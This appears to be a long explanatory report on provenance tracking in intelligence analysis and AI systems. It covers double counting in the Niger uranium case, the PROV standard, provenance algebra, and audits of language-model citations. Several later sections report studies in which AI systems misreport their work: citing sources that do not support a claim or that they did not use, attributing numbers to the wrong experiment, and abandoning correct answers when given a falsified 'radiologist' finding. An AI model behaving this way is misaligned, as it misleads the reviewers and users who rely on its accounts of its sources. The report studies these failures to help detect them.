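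Covariance intersection does better when sources have different strengths. Suppose a radar measures distance well and direction badly, with variances of 1 and 16, while a camera does the reverse. Combining them this way gives a variance of about 1.9 for both measurements, which is much better overall than either sensor alone. The variances are still twice what they could be if the operator knew that the sensors' errors were unrelated.

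Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the best possible guarantee for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. A better formula therefore can't recover the loss, and any improvement has to come from knowing more about how the estimates are related. According to Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, research on fusion without such knowledge is mature, while fusion with partial knowledge is still an active area.

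Provenance is one way to supply that knowledge. If the records show that both estimates with a variance of 4 came from the same measurement, the correct combined variance is 4. If they came from separate instruments with nothing in common, it is 2. If the errors partly overlap, engineers have to measure how much. A covariance of 2, for example, gives a combined variance of 3. Separate origins are good evidence of independence but do not prove it, because two cameras on different aircraft can both look through the same fog.

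Covariance intersection applies to measurements with variances, so it does not fit the warehouse reports directly, but a similar rule could give the three reports weights that add up to one. Together they would then multiply the odds by 4 only once, giving 31%, which is correct if one agent's report was repeated twice. If the reports had come from three independent informants, the officer would see 31% when the evidence supported 88%, and might leave a real weapons store alone. Without a record of where the reports came from, the software risks either overcounting repeated reports or undercounting independent ones.

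### The Niger uranium documents

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq, which relied on Curveball for biological weapons, also included a claim that Iraq was trying to buy uranium ore and yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. *Niger Uranium, Some Background II* (2005), a blog post, reproduces the WMD Commission's pages on the subject. The Commission found that the part about Niger came mainly from three reports that a single foreign intelligence service had given the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. One included what was supposedly the verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons.

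The common origin was stated openly at first. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* records an early caveat that the intelligence came "exclusively" from one foreign service's report.

Days after the estimate appeared, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a package of documents about the alleged sale. State Department analysts soon warned other agencies that they doubted the papers were genuine. The International Atomic Energy Agency received copies the following year and immediately recognised them as forgeries. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that the original reporting had also been based on the forged documents, and in April 2003 it recalled all three reports.

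A forger can produce a contract whether or not Iraq wants uranium, so the right multiplier for the three reports together was close to 1. Counting them as one source would have reduced the error but not removed it, because that source was worthless as evidence.

Caveats went missing as well. In January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked why analysts thought Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. CIA analysts replied with a paper that cited "fragmentary reporting" on uranium from Africa but left out the doubts about the documents. The October estimate did include the State Department's dissent, but in the section on aluminium tubes, where a reader of the uranium passage had no reason to look for it. According to *Niger Conclusions*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, it ended up there by accident, partly because the agencies were drafting in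 a hurry.

The CIA had also looked for its own evidence by sending Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no uranium contract, but also described a 1999 meeting with Iraqis who, he thought, had wanted to discuss yellowcake. The Senate committee found that most analysts took Wilson's report as support for the original reporting, while State Department analysts took it as support for their doubts. The report had a separate origin, but it supported a possible Iraqi interest in uranium, not a sale. Someone who simply counted it as a fourth report on uranium from Niger would have missed that difference.

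Britain's own claim about African uranium is harder to judge. Britain published it in September 2002, and President Bush cited it in his State of the Union address in January 2003. According to a CIA paper quoted in an exhibit on the Justice Department's website, when the agency raised doubts, the British said they had corroborating information but did not share it. The CIA therefore could not check whether the information came from the same documents.

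The British intelligence may not have relied on the forged documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* (2004) reported that British and American inquiries had found some merit in the claim. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) disputed that this vindicated the administration, noting that the head of the postwar weapons search had found no conclusive proof. By June 2003, the CIA's view was that, without the forged documents, there was too little other reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium from abroad. False corroboration is well established for the three reports the CIA held, but not for the British intelligence.

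Recalling the reports did not correct the papers that analysts had based on them. The Senate committee found that, as of July 2004, neither the CIA nor the Defense Intelligence Agency had published a correction outside its own agency. The same problem would arise if the warehouse agent turned out to be a liar. The estimate should go back to 10%, but whoever corrected it would have to know that his story entered the calculation three times. Removing only the report with his name on it would leave the estimate at 64%.

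### The facts that have to survive

A reviewer can detect these faults only if certain facts come through every stage of fusion with the estimate.

| Fault | Facts the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| One source counted several times | The original observer behind each report, or a note that the origin is unknown |
| Outdated starting figure | The starting figure and the date of the observation behind it |
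| Estimate that returns to its sender | The measurements that each estimate already includes |
| Records matched to the wrong object | Which records the software merged, and how certain each match was |
| Real change mistaken for a contradiction | The date of each observation, separate from the date of the report |
| Missing caveat | The source's own doubts, attached to the claim they concern |
| Source withdrawn after use | Every estimate that used the source, and how much it contributed |

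Most of these facts can be shared without exposing a source. For example, a code number on both the agent's report and the allied one would reveal the double counting, as long as the two services use the same number for the same person.

If an ally refuses to share even that, the origin remains unknown, and the estimate should reflect this. Suppose we know that the newspaper copied the agent but not where the allied service got its information. The probability is then 31% if the ally was repeating the agent and 64% if it had its own informant. An officer who saw both figures would have good reason to ask the ally about its source before approving anything.

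## Can software record how a conclusion was derived?

Software can record most of what a reviewer needs to check a fused estimate, as long as it logs the inputs and outputs of each step. A common format for such records has existed since 2013, and database researchers have worked out what a program can calculate from them. It is harder to get everyone involved to keep records, including organisations that are reluctant to.

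### The PROV model

The common format is PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard, which describes the history of data with three kinds of item. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an image, a report or an estimate. An activity, such as a scoring run, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. To avoid confusion with this use of "agent", the secret agent in the warehouse case is called the informant here.

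An entity has "fixed aspects", so a change to one of them produces a new entity. Moreau and Missier treat a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities, connected by the activity of driving. Likewise, the warehouse's site record before and after a clerk's update would be two entities, and the new version would still be traceable to the old image.

Four relations do most of the work. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *was generated by* an activity. One entity *was derived from* another if the earlier one affected it, and an entity *was attributed to* the agent responsible for it. The warehouse case looks like this:

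| Item | Relation | What it points back to |
|---|---|---|
| 88% estimate | was generated by | Scoring run |
| Scoring run | used | Site record, informant's report, allied report, newspaper article |
| 88% estimate | was derived from | The same four documents |
| Site record | was derived from | Six-year-old image |
| Informant's report | was derived from | Informant's account |
| Allied report | was derived from | Informant's account |
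| Newspaper article | was derived from | Informant's account |
| Informant's account | was attributed to | Informant |

Every relation points back in time, so a program can start at the 88% and follow the links until they run out. Here it would reach the same informant by three different routes, which is a sign of false corroboration.

The officer's own system could write the rows about the scoring run automatically. It could not write the rows about the allied report or the newspaper article, because they describe what happened in a foreign intelligence service and a newsroom. Someone at the service or the newspaper has to supply the link, or an analyst has to work it out and type it in.

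Moreau and Missier also warn that when a process uses one thing and then produces another, this does not prove that the second derives from the first. A painting does not derive from paint that the painter mixed but never put on the canvas. A scoring program might likewise open a fifth document and give it no weight. The standard leaves open how to establish that one thing affected another. A log that only lists opened files therefore mixes sources that affected the conclusion with sources that didn't. ODNI tries to avoid this confusion by keeping an analyst's background reading in a separate list.

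### Where, why and how

Database researchers have split the question "where did this come from?" into three more precise questions. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan explain them in *Provenance in Databases* (2009) using an invented travel website. One table lists travel agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists the tours they offer. A query for agencies that offer boat tours returns a list that includes BayTours and its phone number.

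Where-provenance identifies the cell from which the database copied a value. The phone number came from a cell in BayTours' row of the agency table. Why-provenance lists each set of rows that is enough to produce the answer. BayTours has two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey, so there are two such sets, each containing the agency's row and one tour's row. A plain list of all three rows would not show that BayTours could cancel either tour and still appear in the answer. How-provenance also records how the query combined the rows, including whether it used any of them more than once.

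Where-provenance would help the officer find a mistyped coordinate, since it links the position on the map to the cell that supplied it. Detecting double counting requires how-provenance, because the other two kinds do not record whether an input was used more than once.

Cheney and colleagues also show that two queries can have different how-provenance even if they always return the same answer, because they reach it by different steps. The record describes the calculation that ran, so a reviewer should not treat it as a measure of how much evidence exists in the world.

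### Sources as algebra

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, found a compact way to write how-provenance. They give every input row a letter, and the database combines the letters as it answers a query. If a result needs two rows together, the database multiplies their letters. If the same result can be reached in different ways, it adds the expressions for those ways. The semiring in the title is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic but don't require subtraction.

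One result in the example has the formula 2s² + rs. It can be derived in three ways, two that use row s twice and one that uses rows r and s together. Another result has the formula 2r² + rs. Both results depend on the same two rows, but if r proves unreliable, only the first can still be derived, because setting r to 0 reduces the first formula to 2s² and the second to 0.

In the warehouse case, call the three reports r₁, r₂ and r₃. The system used them together, so their part of the formula is a product. Once someone has traced each report to the informant's account, a, the program can substitute:

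r₁ · r₂ · r₃ = a · a · a = a³

The only distinct source is a, and its exponent is the number of times it entered the calculation. A program can flag exponents above 1 without any knowledge of warehouses or weapons.

If the allied service had its own informant, b, the formula would be a²b. If nobody knows where the ally got its information, the program can write a²u, where u is the unknown source, and calculate the estimate once assuming u is the same informant as a and once assuming u is someone else.

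The formula would be a sum if the system instead flagged any building that at least one report linked to weapons. With an independent informant behind the allied report, the sum would be 2a + b, and withdrawing a would leave b, so the flag would stay. Withdrawing a from the product a²b gives 0. This means only that the estimate has lost its basis and the software has to recalculate it from whatever remains, not that the warehouse is empty.

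The letters can stand for things other than sources, such as security classifications. Senellart (2017), in *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases*, uses the staff list of a fictitious intelligence agency, in which every row has a classification. A query asks which cities have at least two employees. When a result depends on several rows together, it takes the highest of their classifications. If there are several ways to derive the result, it takes the lowest classification among them. The three Paris rows are restricted, confidential and top secret. The restricted and confidential rows are enough to show that Paris has at least two employees, so a reader with confidential clearance can see the result even though a top-secret row also supports it.

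This is more precise than giving an output the highest classification of any data the system has processed, and agencies could probably share more if they used it. It would not help with the warehouse estimate, which combines all of its sources in a single product and so takes the classification of the most secret one.

The algebra was made for databases, and it has limits even there. According to Senellart, it needs an extra operation for queries that subtract one set of rows from another and a more elaborate structure for totals and averages, and it cannot represent where-provenance at all. A neural network that labels images doesn't select or join rows, so it can appear in the algebra's formulas only as a single opaque step that takes an image and returns a label.

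### Withdrawing a source

In *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020), Friedman, Rye and colleagues present DIVE, a system they built to add judgments to a PROV record. An analyst or a program can attach a confidence level to any source, document or processing step, using the scales in ODNI's analytic standards.

The demonstration examines the claim that an invented cargo ship, the *Lady Ada*, was in the United States. Three chains of evidence support the claim, based on the ship's own transponder signals, an article in a shipping newspaper and a post on Twitter. DIVE works out which sources and steps are essential to each item in the record. When a user switches off everything the ship reported about itself, the transponder chain disappears, but the other two still support the claim.

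If the user also switches off named-entity recognition, the software that picks out names in text, the claim loses its support. The newspaper and the Twitter post were separate sources, but the same kind of program had processed both and could have misread the ship's name in each. Counting sources would not reveal this, so DIVE's sidebar lists the types of source and the types of processing behind a claim, as well as the individual sources, to show users how diverse the support is.

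DIVE can also pass confidence scores from a source to the information derived from it. In one example, an analyst gives a document a confidence of 0.1, and the low score spreads to everything derived from the document, even though its publisher started with a fairly high score. Where several chains of derivation meet, the user chooses whether to use the lowest score, the highest or the average.

Under these rules, false corroboration would not raise confidence. If the warehouse informant's account had a confidence of 0.6 and all three reports inherited it, the lowest, highest and average scores would all be 0.6. But three independent informants with scores of 0.6 would get the same result, so real corroboration would not raise confidence either. Covariance intersection has the same drawback. Friedman and colleagues suggest adding Bayesian methods that raise confidence when diverse sources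 agree. That would be an improvement only if the software first checked that the sources were distinct.

Friedman and colleagues demonstrated DIVE on a simplified exercise and left a user study for later. CISpaces, a tool from Southampton, St Andrews and other universities, got slightly further. Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues designed it with working analysts, as they describe in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis* (2022). It lets analysts diagram the arguments for and against each hypothesis, and it keeps a PROV record for every piece of information.

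Their scenario is set in a fictional city where a pumping station has exploded and people nearby are falling ill. One innocent explanation for the illness is that emergency crews are handing out contaminated local water. The record traces that claim to a crisis report based on water samples and field observations, and the dates show that the report is a year old. When the analyst raises this as an objection, CISpaces rejects the claim and everything that depends on it. Of the two remaining hypotheses, only the one in which a bomb contained toxic material still explains the illness.

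Six expert analysts from Britain and the United States evaluated CISpaces by watching a ten-minute video and answering 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions, but none of them used the software for the study. Most of the median ratings were favourable. All six considered it very important to track provenance, provided that nobody could edit the record and it was unobtrusive until they wanted it. One analyst had experienced false corroboration, saying that a single piece of information often arrives in different forms and looks like several.

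Toniolo and colleagues conclude that their methods may improve analysts' performance, but they measured only opinions, from very few people, and some were unfavourable. One analyst expected that drawing the diagrams would increase the time required tenfold, adding that "time is the one thing that analysts don't have". Several thought the tool would be more useful for training or long-term analysis, which are very different from an officer's approval of targets.

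### Capturing the steps

The examples so far start from a record that already exists. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) focuses more on how to get one from many connected systems that belong to different organisations. It defines decision provenance as a record of the inputs that led to a decision, the nature of the decision and its effects. Tracing this record forward from a withdrawn source would let someone find every decision that relied on it. The record can also trigger action while the system is running. For example, a rule could exclude expired data from a calculation, which would have kept out the six-year-old image.

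Singh and colleagues describe two ways to capture provenance. With disclosed provenance, programmers write instructions into each application about what to record. The record is readable, but it omits anything the programmers didn't think of. With observed provenance, the operating system or another underlying layer records data moving between programs, whether or not their developers cooperated. This misses less, but the record can become enormous, and much of it will be irrelevant. Singh and colleagues expect most systems to need both, along with manual entries for things no software can observe, such as what an employee intended.

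Recent work applies these ideas to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and runs other software to carry it out. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover them. For each call to a model, it records the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. It then links the call to the data and processing steps around it. Programmers turn this on by adding a marker to each function and a wrapper around the model, so the records are mainly disclosed provenance.

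The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. After each layer, a physics simulation scores the possible settings for the next one, and a language model picks among them. Since each choice influences the next and a print can have thousands of layers, one bad choice can spoil much of the object. With the record, an engineer can trace a suspicious layer back to the choice, the prompt and the sensor data behind it. This was an early trial, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

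A stored prompt does not show which parts of it shaped the answer, and links that software adds automatically have a similar weakness. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) describes a method that links two steps when a distinctive string from one tool's output, such as a file name or web address, reappears in a later request. A match is good evidence that the agent reused the string, but it does not show that the string caused the result. If the agent paraphrases a report, there may be no matching string.

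*LMLineage* (2026) handles rewording by comparing each sentence an agent writes with the material it was given, by both wording and meaning. It reserves part of the score for the model's own knowledge, because a sentence can resemble a document that the model didn't need. The test set had only 71 sentences, all from Chinese question-answering sessions on the web. Comparing every line was less accurate overall than a quicker method, because it attributed sentences to web pages too often. Such links are estimates, and a record that stores them beside logged events should label them as estimates.

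### What recording costs

Logging a link when the step happens takes little processor time or storage. In tests of AI agents that store and reuse what they have learned, *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found that logging added 1.8 milliseconds of processor time and 384 bytes per episode. At that rate, the links from 10,000 episodes would take up less than 4 megabytes.

Using a separate language model to work out the links took far more time and computation. It required around 14 or 15 extra model calls per episode, which added about 58 seconds with one model and more than five minutes with another. This is a strong reason to record links during the episode, when the software already has them.

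Protecting a record against tampering also takes little time. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches a digital signature to each item in an agent's memory, and checking one item takes about 82 microseconds. A typical call to a large language model takes between a tenth of a second and a full second, so the delay would not be noticeable.

These figures cover small links and signatures, but not storing the images and documents that the links lead to or entering information that software cannot observe. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, lists storage, complicated logging, exposure of private information and manual annotation as drawbacks of more detailed records. It recommends matching the detail to the use. A link from each claim to its source may be enough for a low-risk question-answering system, but agents that operate other software need a record of where each input came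 from.

The figures also don't measure coverage, the share of a system's real steps that end up in the record. Coverage is hard to measure because missing steps aren't there to be counted. One partial check is to compare the plan with the log. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) distinguishes the planned structure of a process from the record of what ran. If the plan has twelve steps and the log has nine, someone should look for the other three. But this check would not catch an unplanned step, such as an analyst copying a coordinate from a chat message.

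### Where records fail

Friedman and colleagues assume that every program logs its work correctly, completely and in suitable detail, and they warn that the results become unusable or even misleading if one does not. For example, if the log left out the link between the newspaper and the informant, DIVE would list the newspaper as a separate source. When a user withdrew the informant to test the estimate, it would still appear to have independent support, and the officer might trust it more than before.

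The chain of provenance records breaks most often between organisations. Singh and colleagues note that visibility over data is usually lost once it crosses a technical or administrative boundary. PROV gives two organisations a common format, but they also have to be willing to exchange records, and they may be reluctant because a record can be evidence of who was at fault. A record can also clear someone of blame, which gives careful organisations a reason to keep one. A buyer of data or services can require access to these records in the contract, but an intelligence agency has less leverage over an ally that shares information as a favour.

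Secrecy creates gaps even where everyone keeps good records. An enemy would want a graph that leads from a conclusion to an informant, so the record may need more protection than the conclusion. The analysts who evaluated CISpaces raised security restrictions as an obstacle to sharing their work. An agency can remove the secret part of a graph before passing it on, but it should leave a visible gap so that the next reader doesn't think the trail ends there.

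Some entries in the record will be false. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a guide to safeguards for AI systems, recommends digital signatures and hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a document. These can show who supplied a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether its contents are true. Valid signatures on the foreign service's reports of the Niger uranium deal would not have revealed that the contract was forged.

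Honest mistakes are probably more common. An analyst might link the allied report to the wrong informant, or record a guess as a fact. PROV partly addresses this with bundles, which allow a record to have its own provenance. A reviewer could then see who added a link and when, and ask that person how they knew.

Even a complete and accurate record can be too large for anyone to read. The picture of the *Lady Ada* evidence fits on one screen, but Friedman and colleagues say their display would be uninformative for a massive machine-learning pipeline unless it filtered out most of the steps. People also need to see different parts of the record depending on their role. Singh and colleagues suggest that a member of the public may want only the names of the organisations involved, while a regulator needs much more.

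Souza and colleagues' software includes a chat window where users can ask about the record in ordinary language. An officer could ask how many people claim to have seen weapons in the warehouse and get an answer in seconds. That answer would also be an AI output, so the officer would need to be able to trace it to the entries it came from.

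## Can a language model's conclusion be traced to its sources?

Suppose a language model in the warehouse system reads the site record and the three reports, then writes, "The building has held small arms since March." A log of the prompt and the four documents would not show which document, if any, led to that sentence.

Unlike a database, a language model computes each word from the whole prompt and its weights, so no step visibly takes a fact from one document. Some of the content may come from the training data instead of the prompt. If that data included old news stories about the warehouse, the words "small arms" could come from those.

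Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, have the same problem on a larger scale. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that records of these agents' work often show what an agent did but not which source supports each claim. For example, a record might list the 200 web pages an agent opened without showing which one to check for a particular claim.

### Ways to attach a source

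| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations the model writes | A question and some retrieved passages | An answer with a source marked after each sentence | Whether the model used the marked source |
| Matching afterwards | A finished sentence and candidate passages | The passage that best supports the sentence | Whether the model used that passage |
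| Removal tests | The same question with a passage taken out | How much less likely the answer becomes | Where the answer came from, if other passages or the model's memory could also supply it |
| Tracing to training data | An answer, the model's weights and its training data | Training items ranked by estimated influence | Which of the supplied documents mattered |

Many commercial products rely on citations that the model writes. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then puts a marker after each sentence to indicate its source. The model generates these markers the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so it can get them wrong in the same ways.

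Matching a model's sentences to sources after it has written them usually involves a second model that checks whether one text implies another. This method can find a good source for a sentence even if the first model wrote the sentence from memory. The source helps a reader check the sentence, but it doesn't show how the first model arrived at it.

Removal tests come closer to measuring influence, but they can underestimate it when sources repeat the same information. In the warehouse case, the newspaper article, the agent's report and the allied report all contain the same claim, so removing any one of them would barely change the answer. All three could therefore score close to zero even if the sentence depended entirely on them. The tool ContextCite partly addresses this by removing passages in many random combinations.

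*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to trace an answer to training data. Researchers can estimate afterwards how much each training item affected the probability of the answer, which ranks the items but gives no certainty. They can also put hidden markers in the data before training and look for traces of them in the output, which is more definite but works only for marked data. According to Hohensinner and colleagues, outsiders can investigate such links only if the developer discloses both the weights and the training data. An agency that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have access to either.

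### Support and faithfulness

Citation support means that the cited source backs the statement, while citation faithfulness means that the model used that source to reach it. A citation can be supported but unfaithful, as when a model states a fact it learned in training and then cites a document that happens to support it.

In one example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and gave it five passages. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him that supports the answer. They then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

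The original citation would pass any check of whether the source supports the answer. But four words were enough to change the citation, which suggests that the model chose it by matching words. Ledger's role is famous, so the model may well have remembered it from training. The test can't determine whether it did, because it shows what affects the choice of citation, not where the answer came from.

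In the main version of this test, about 14% of the model's citations moved on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third set and 3% on questions about other web pages. A citation that does not move could still be unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful overall, although the test could have missed a difference of less than about seven percentage points.

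Even when the cited source supports a statement, faithfulness matters to a reviewer who has to judge how old the evidence is or correct a conclusion after a source fails. Someone who only wants to know whether the statement is true doesn't need it, because they can check the source. If the model took "small arms" from old news stories but cited the agent's recent report, the officer would mistake old news for a new sighting. And if the agent turned out to be lying, the model might still write the same sentence after his report was removed.

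Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether answers came from memory. They replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the supplied passages and asked the question again. If a model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. The rate generally rose with size within one model family. Four of the models cited reliably, and they attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers.

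These rates depend on how implausible the false date is. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. A model might normally use a passage but reject an absurd date in it, so the higher figures probably overstate how often models ignore their sources. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model in the main family gave the date in the passage, added the date it recalled and warned that the source looked wrong. This is more useful to a reviewer, who would want to see both dates and the warning.

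Abbas and colleagues found that support checkers, which don't require this kind of experiment, did no better than chance at detecting answers from memory. They attribute this to the model picking a citation that agrees with what it wrote from memory. That is convincing for ordinary citations, where there is no contradiction to find. In this test, however, the false dates made the cited passages contradict the remembered answers, and the checkers still missed the contradiction.

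On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the only model tested. The best methods, which compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages, averaged 0.79. But when Abbas and colleagues used such a score to flag answers, at most 45% of the flags were correct. The score mostly reflected whether the model already knew the answer. One model still followed the edited passage in 191 of the 220 cases where it knew the answer.

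*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) intervenes on a model's internal components to find out which ones affect its citations. It argues that a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory, so reading the output is not enough to tell which it used. Intervening on the components requires access to the model's weights, which users of closed commercial models do not have.

### Do the cited sources back the claims?

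Support is easier to measure, and researchers have measured it much more often. Results from before 2026 were poor. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that in 2025 Wu and colleagues tested seven models and found that between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their citations.

In spring 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery examined 98,020 claims from the summaries that Google puts above its search results (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They conflicted with about 4% and did not address another 7%, based on the text the software could retrieve.

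A September 2026 audit of the same product on health questions was much less favourable. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. The two audits used different questions and checking software, so the gap does not show that Google's summaries got worse. Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between how well the sources supported a summary and how accurate it was by physicians' standards.

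*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined citations in research agents' reports from 14 models, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts cited. Among the frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who checks only that a link opens a page on the right topic could easily miss these unsupported facts.

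The reports' citations became less reliable as the models searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their facts fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The scoring was strict because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant to attribute to that source. On an older benchmark described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), such systems had citation accuracy between 78% and 94%.

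Many citations that don't support their claims still lead to real documents. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited biomedical answers from three open-weight models and found that nearly all the citations from two of the models referred to real papers or trials. Of the 4,649 real citations across all three, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it.

An accurate quotation doesn't always support the conclusion it accompanies. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) examined correct answers that quoted the supplied records word for word. The quotations established the answer in 35 of 54 cases for Google's Gemini but in only 3 of 98 for Meta's Llama. In one case, a model claimed that a company was not preparing a funding round, but supported this with a sentence about last year's accounts that didn't mention funding.

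Newer models still overstate what their sources establish. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six frontier systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether 40 research questions had already been studied. The questions came from newly accepted papers, which the search excluded. The models described a cited paper as nearly or fully answering the question 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the same models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. In another part of the study, such checks kept 230 of 245 correct descriptions, so the models weren't rejecting everything.

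A separate checking step therefore looks worthwhile, though it tests only whether a source supports a claim, and the checkers also make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested how well eight models could make that judgement. They scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on a measure that penalises both wrongly approving claims and wrongly rejecting them, where 1 is perfect. The test was deliberately hard, with few supported claims. Many audits also use software for checking, so their percentages are approximate.

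Longer workflows have more points where a source can be lost. In some research systems, one agent makes a plan, several others take notes and another writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) warns its human checkers that the writing agent may draw on both the notes, which usually have citations, and the plan, which usually doesn't. Revision can also remove citations. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that when one research agent reviewed and revised its own reports, 68% of the new versions had no citations.

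### Numbers from the wrong experiment

An AI agent that runs its own experiments leaves result files that people can check directly. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used these files to trace the numbers in papers that nine AI agents had written about 15 open research problems.

Human annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. Some were settings rather than results, and the agent's files supported most of the others. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 were missing. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another gave a cost multiplier of 1.57, which appeared in the files only as a running time in seconds.

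Searching the files for a number would not catch such errors, because the number is there. A simple search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each matching entry in the result files:

score = shared words ÷ √(words in either × words around the number in the paper)

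Suppose the text around a number has 8 distinct words, the file entry has 5, and they share 3. Together they have 10 distinct words, so the score is 3 ÷ √(10 × 8), or about 0.34. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The real number has to score higher than all of them, which guards against chance matches in files full of similar values.

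In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched a result of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", and the checker certified it. In another, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11, and the checker rejected it. The annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

The checker certified 85 numbers as traceable, and the annotators agreed on 78 of them, an error rate of 8%. But it certified only about a quarter of the results, and most of the rest were traceable too. A missing certification is therefore a reason to check a number more closely, but not evidence that it is wrong.

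A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers from the same evidence but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods worked better together. Among numbers not used to tune the checker, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

Across 99 papers, the checker certified an average of 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, and 8% to 17% of those from the other seven. These are minimum figures, and the labelled samples were small and came from one benchmark. Still, the same fault could easily affect a decision-support system. If the 88% belonged to the building next door, a search of the logs would find "88%" and appear to confirm it.

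### A false finding from "a radiologist"

When sources disagree, the way each one is presented may affect which one a model follows. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested this in a small pilot in August 2026. Four Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about medical images, then received a false finding, either as the output of an image-analysis tool they could call or as a quoted sentence attributed to a radiologist.

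Claude Opus 5, which the researchers treated as the strongest of the four models, answered 13 of the questions correctly before it received a false finding. It abandoned 10 of those 13 answers when the finding came from the supposed radiologist, but only 1 when the finding came from the tool. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, abandoned most of its correct answers with either source.

The experiment can't show that the word "radiologist" persuaded the model, because the two findings were also presented differently. The radiologist's finding was ordinary text in the user's message, while the tool's was structured data that the model received only if it asked for it. The model may have been giving in to the user or ignoring the tool. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, which suggests that it often ignored the tool. Another model, Claude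 Sonnet 5, didn't call the tool in 7 of its 15 eligible cases, so it never saw the false finding in those cases.

The pilot used 20 questions instead of the planned 251, and all four models came from one company. It is best read as a reason to run a larger study that varies the label and the delivery method separately. If the label matters, a mistaken source label could change a model's conclusion as well as the reviewer's opinion of it.

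### Written reasoning

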